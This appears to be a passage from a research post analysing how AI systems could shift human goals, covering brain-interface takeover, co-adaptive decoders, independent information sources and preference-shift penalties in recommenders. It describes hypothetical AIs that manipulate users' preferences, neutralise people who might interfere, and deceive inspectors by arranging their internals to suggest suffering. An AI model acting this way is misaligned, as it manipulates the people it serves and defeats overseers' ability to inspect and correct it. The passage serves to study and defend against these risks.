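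This comparison may overstate how well people resist words, since Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The argument also has not been demonstrated. Brain stimulation can alter what people want, as some Parkinson's patients treated with implanted electrodes have become elated or more impulsive as a side effect. Steering someone to a particular target is much harder, and there seems to be no published experiment in which an AI has done it.

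niplav's other argument was that an unaligned AI has a reason to remove a person who might interfere with it. In the Queen's Dilemma, the AI might do this by boxing in the person's only piece. With an arrow to r, it could leave the person all their powers and change what they use them for. The person would still be able to move s but would no longer want to.

The recommender and the booking assistant show that an AI can have a reason to change what people aim for without being hostile to them.

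### Interfaces that only read

niplav accepts that an interface that could read the brain but not write to it would rule out the neural takeover, although the AI might learn about human psychology faster. However, a person can usually see what a reading device does with their signals, and what they see can change their brain.

The device's decoder, the program that turns neural signals into words or cursor movements, rewards some patterns of activity over others. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, reports that people can learn to adjust their neural activity even to a decoder that never changes. In practice, the decoder usually learns too, which can speed up the person's learning but can also make the loop unstable.

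If the person and the decoder both correct the same error at once, they can overshoot. Suppose the cursor moves by the person's signal multiplied by the decoder's gain, and the person wants it to move 10 units. With a signal of 8 and a gain of 1, it moves 8. If the person and the decoder each raise their own factor by a quarter, the cursor moves 12.5. If each then cuts back by a fifth, it moves 8 again, and the cycle repeats. If they took turns, the first correction would remove the error and the cycle would stop. *A Human-Machine Joint Learning Framework to Boost Endogenous BCI Training* (2023) describes co-adaptive training in which the person and the machine alternate in this way. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) shows that, under mild assumptions, learning together can still outperform learning with a fixed decoder.

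In the example, the person wants 10 throughout. The decoder changes how they produce the movement, but not their target. Co-adaptive interfaces therefore show a person becoming part of a machine's plant, but they are not evidence that the machine changes what the person wants.

Telling the two kinds of change apart could be difficult. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2026) describes how researchers study an interface that reads muscle signals. They hold the decoder fixed and fit a linear rule that predicts the person's signals from the position of the cursor and its goal, then update the decoder and fit the rule again. They take a change in the rule as evidence that the person has adapted. But if the person's actual rule is curved, a new decoder may move the cursor through different positions, where a different straight line fits best even if the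 person has not changed. *From Neurons to Conversation* raises a similar problem for speech, where better performance may come from the person, the decoder or the language model that supplies likely words.

Read-only access leaves the screen and the conversation in place, so the AI can still influence the target. It may even help the AI regulate r by letting it measure r more accurately. niplav adds that an AI could manipulate someone who is only inspecting it. If it knew which tools the person used to examine its internal workings, it might arrange those workings to suggest that it was suffering from a lack of freedom.

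### Independent sources of information

A person could also draw on sources that the AI does not control. Suppose that at each step r moves a fraction f towards the AI's display m and a fraction g towards an independent source i. It then settles at

(fm + gi) / (f + g),

an average of the two weighted by their influence. If the display shows 0 and the other source 10, equal weights leave the person at 5. To keep the target at 9, the independent source would need nine times the weight of the display.

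That calculation assumes the AI keeps showing 0. For an AI that regulates r, the independent source is a disturbance it can respond to. With equal weights, a display of −10 would bring the person back to 0. Independent sources therefore work best when something limits what the AI can show, or when people give less weight to extreme claims.

The sources also have to stay independent. The people on X who returned to the chronological feed saw only posts from accounts they had chosen to follow, but the algorithm had influenced some of those choices. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI now writes a growing share of social media posts, so someone who checks an AI's claims online may be consulting another AI.

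A person might do better to write the target down before looking at the display. The note would let them see how far r had moved and decide whether they had learned something or drifted, though it would not stop r from moving. It protects the original target only if the person still cares about that target when they read the note.

### An AI with no stake in the target

A third reply is to give the AI an objective that it cannot advance by moving r. This would remove the motive that niplav describes and the one the booking assistant learned, but not the AI's influence on r. Carroll and colleagues' myopic recommender gained nothing from users' future preferences, but it still shifted those preferences in the same direction as the long-term recommender did, by a smaller amount.

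Carroll and colleagues therefore tried penalising the shift itself. They retrained the long-term recommender to satisfy users' current preferences along with their original ones and those they would have developed under random recommendations. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, while the score by original preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The method also worked when they trained the recommender on a model of the users learned from past behaviour, which is all a real company would have. The users in both cases were simulated, with habits the researchers had specified.

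The penalty makes the AI responsible for keeping r near its starting point. If the person changed their mind for a good reason, the AI might resist the change as it would any other disturbance. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that tries to hold preferences still, which is partly why they included random recommendations as a second baseline. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) also investigates stationary preferences as a design objective, and the same worry applies. Random recommendations are an imperfect baseline too, because they still influence people, though not in a direction that anyone chose.

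An AI that neither rewards itself for moving r nor tries to hold it still would influence the person roughly as a newspaper or a colleague does. The view that a slow person governs by setting the target probably still holds in that case, since people have never formed their targets in isolation, but it fails if the AI senses r and corrects it. To find out which kind of AI one has, one would need to disturb the person's target as well as x, and watch r for much longer than the few seconds in which x settles.
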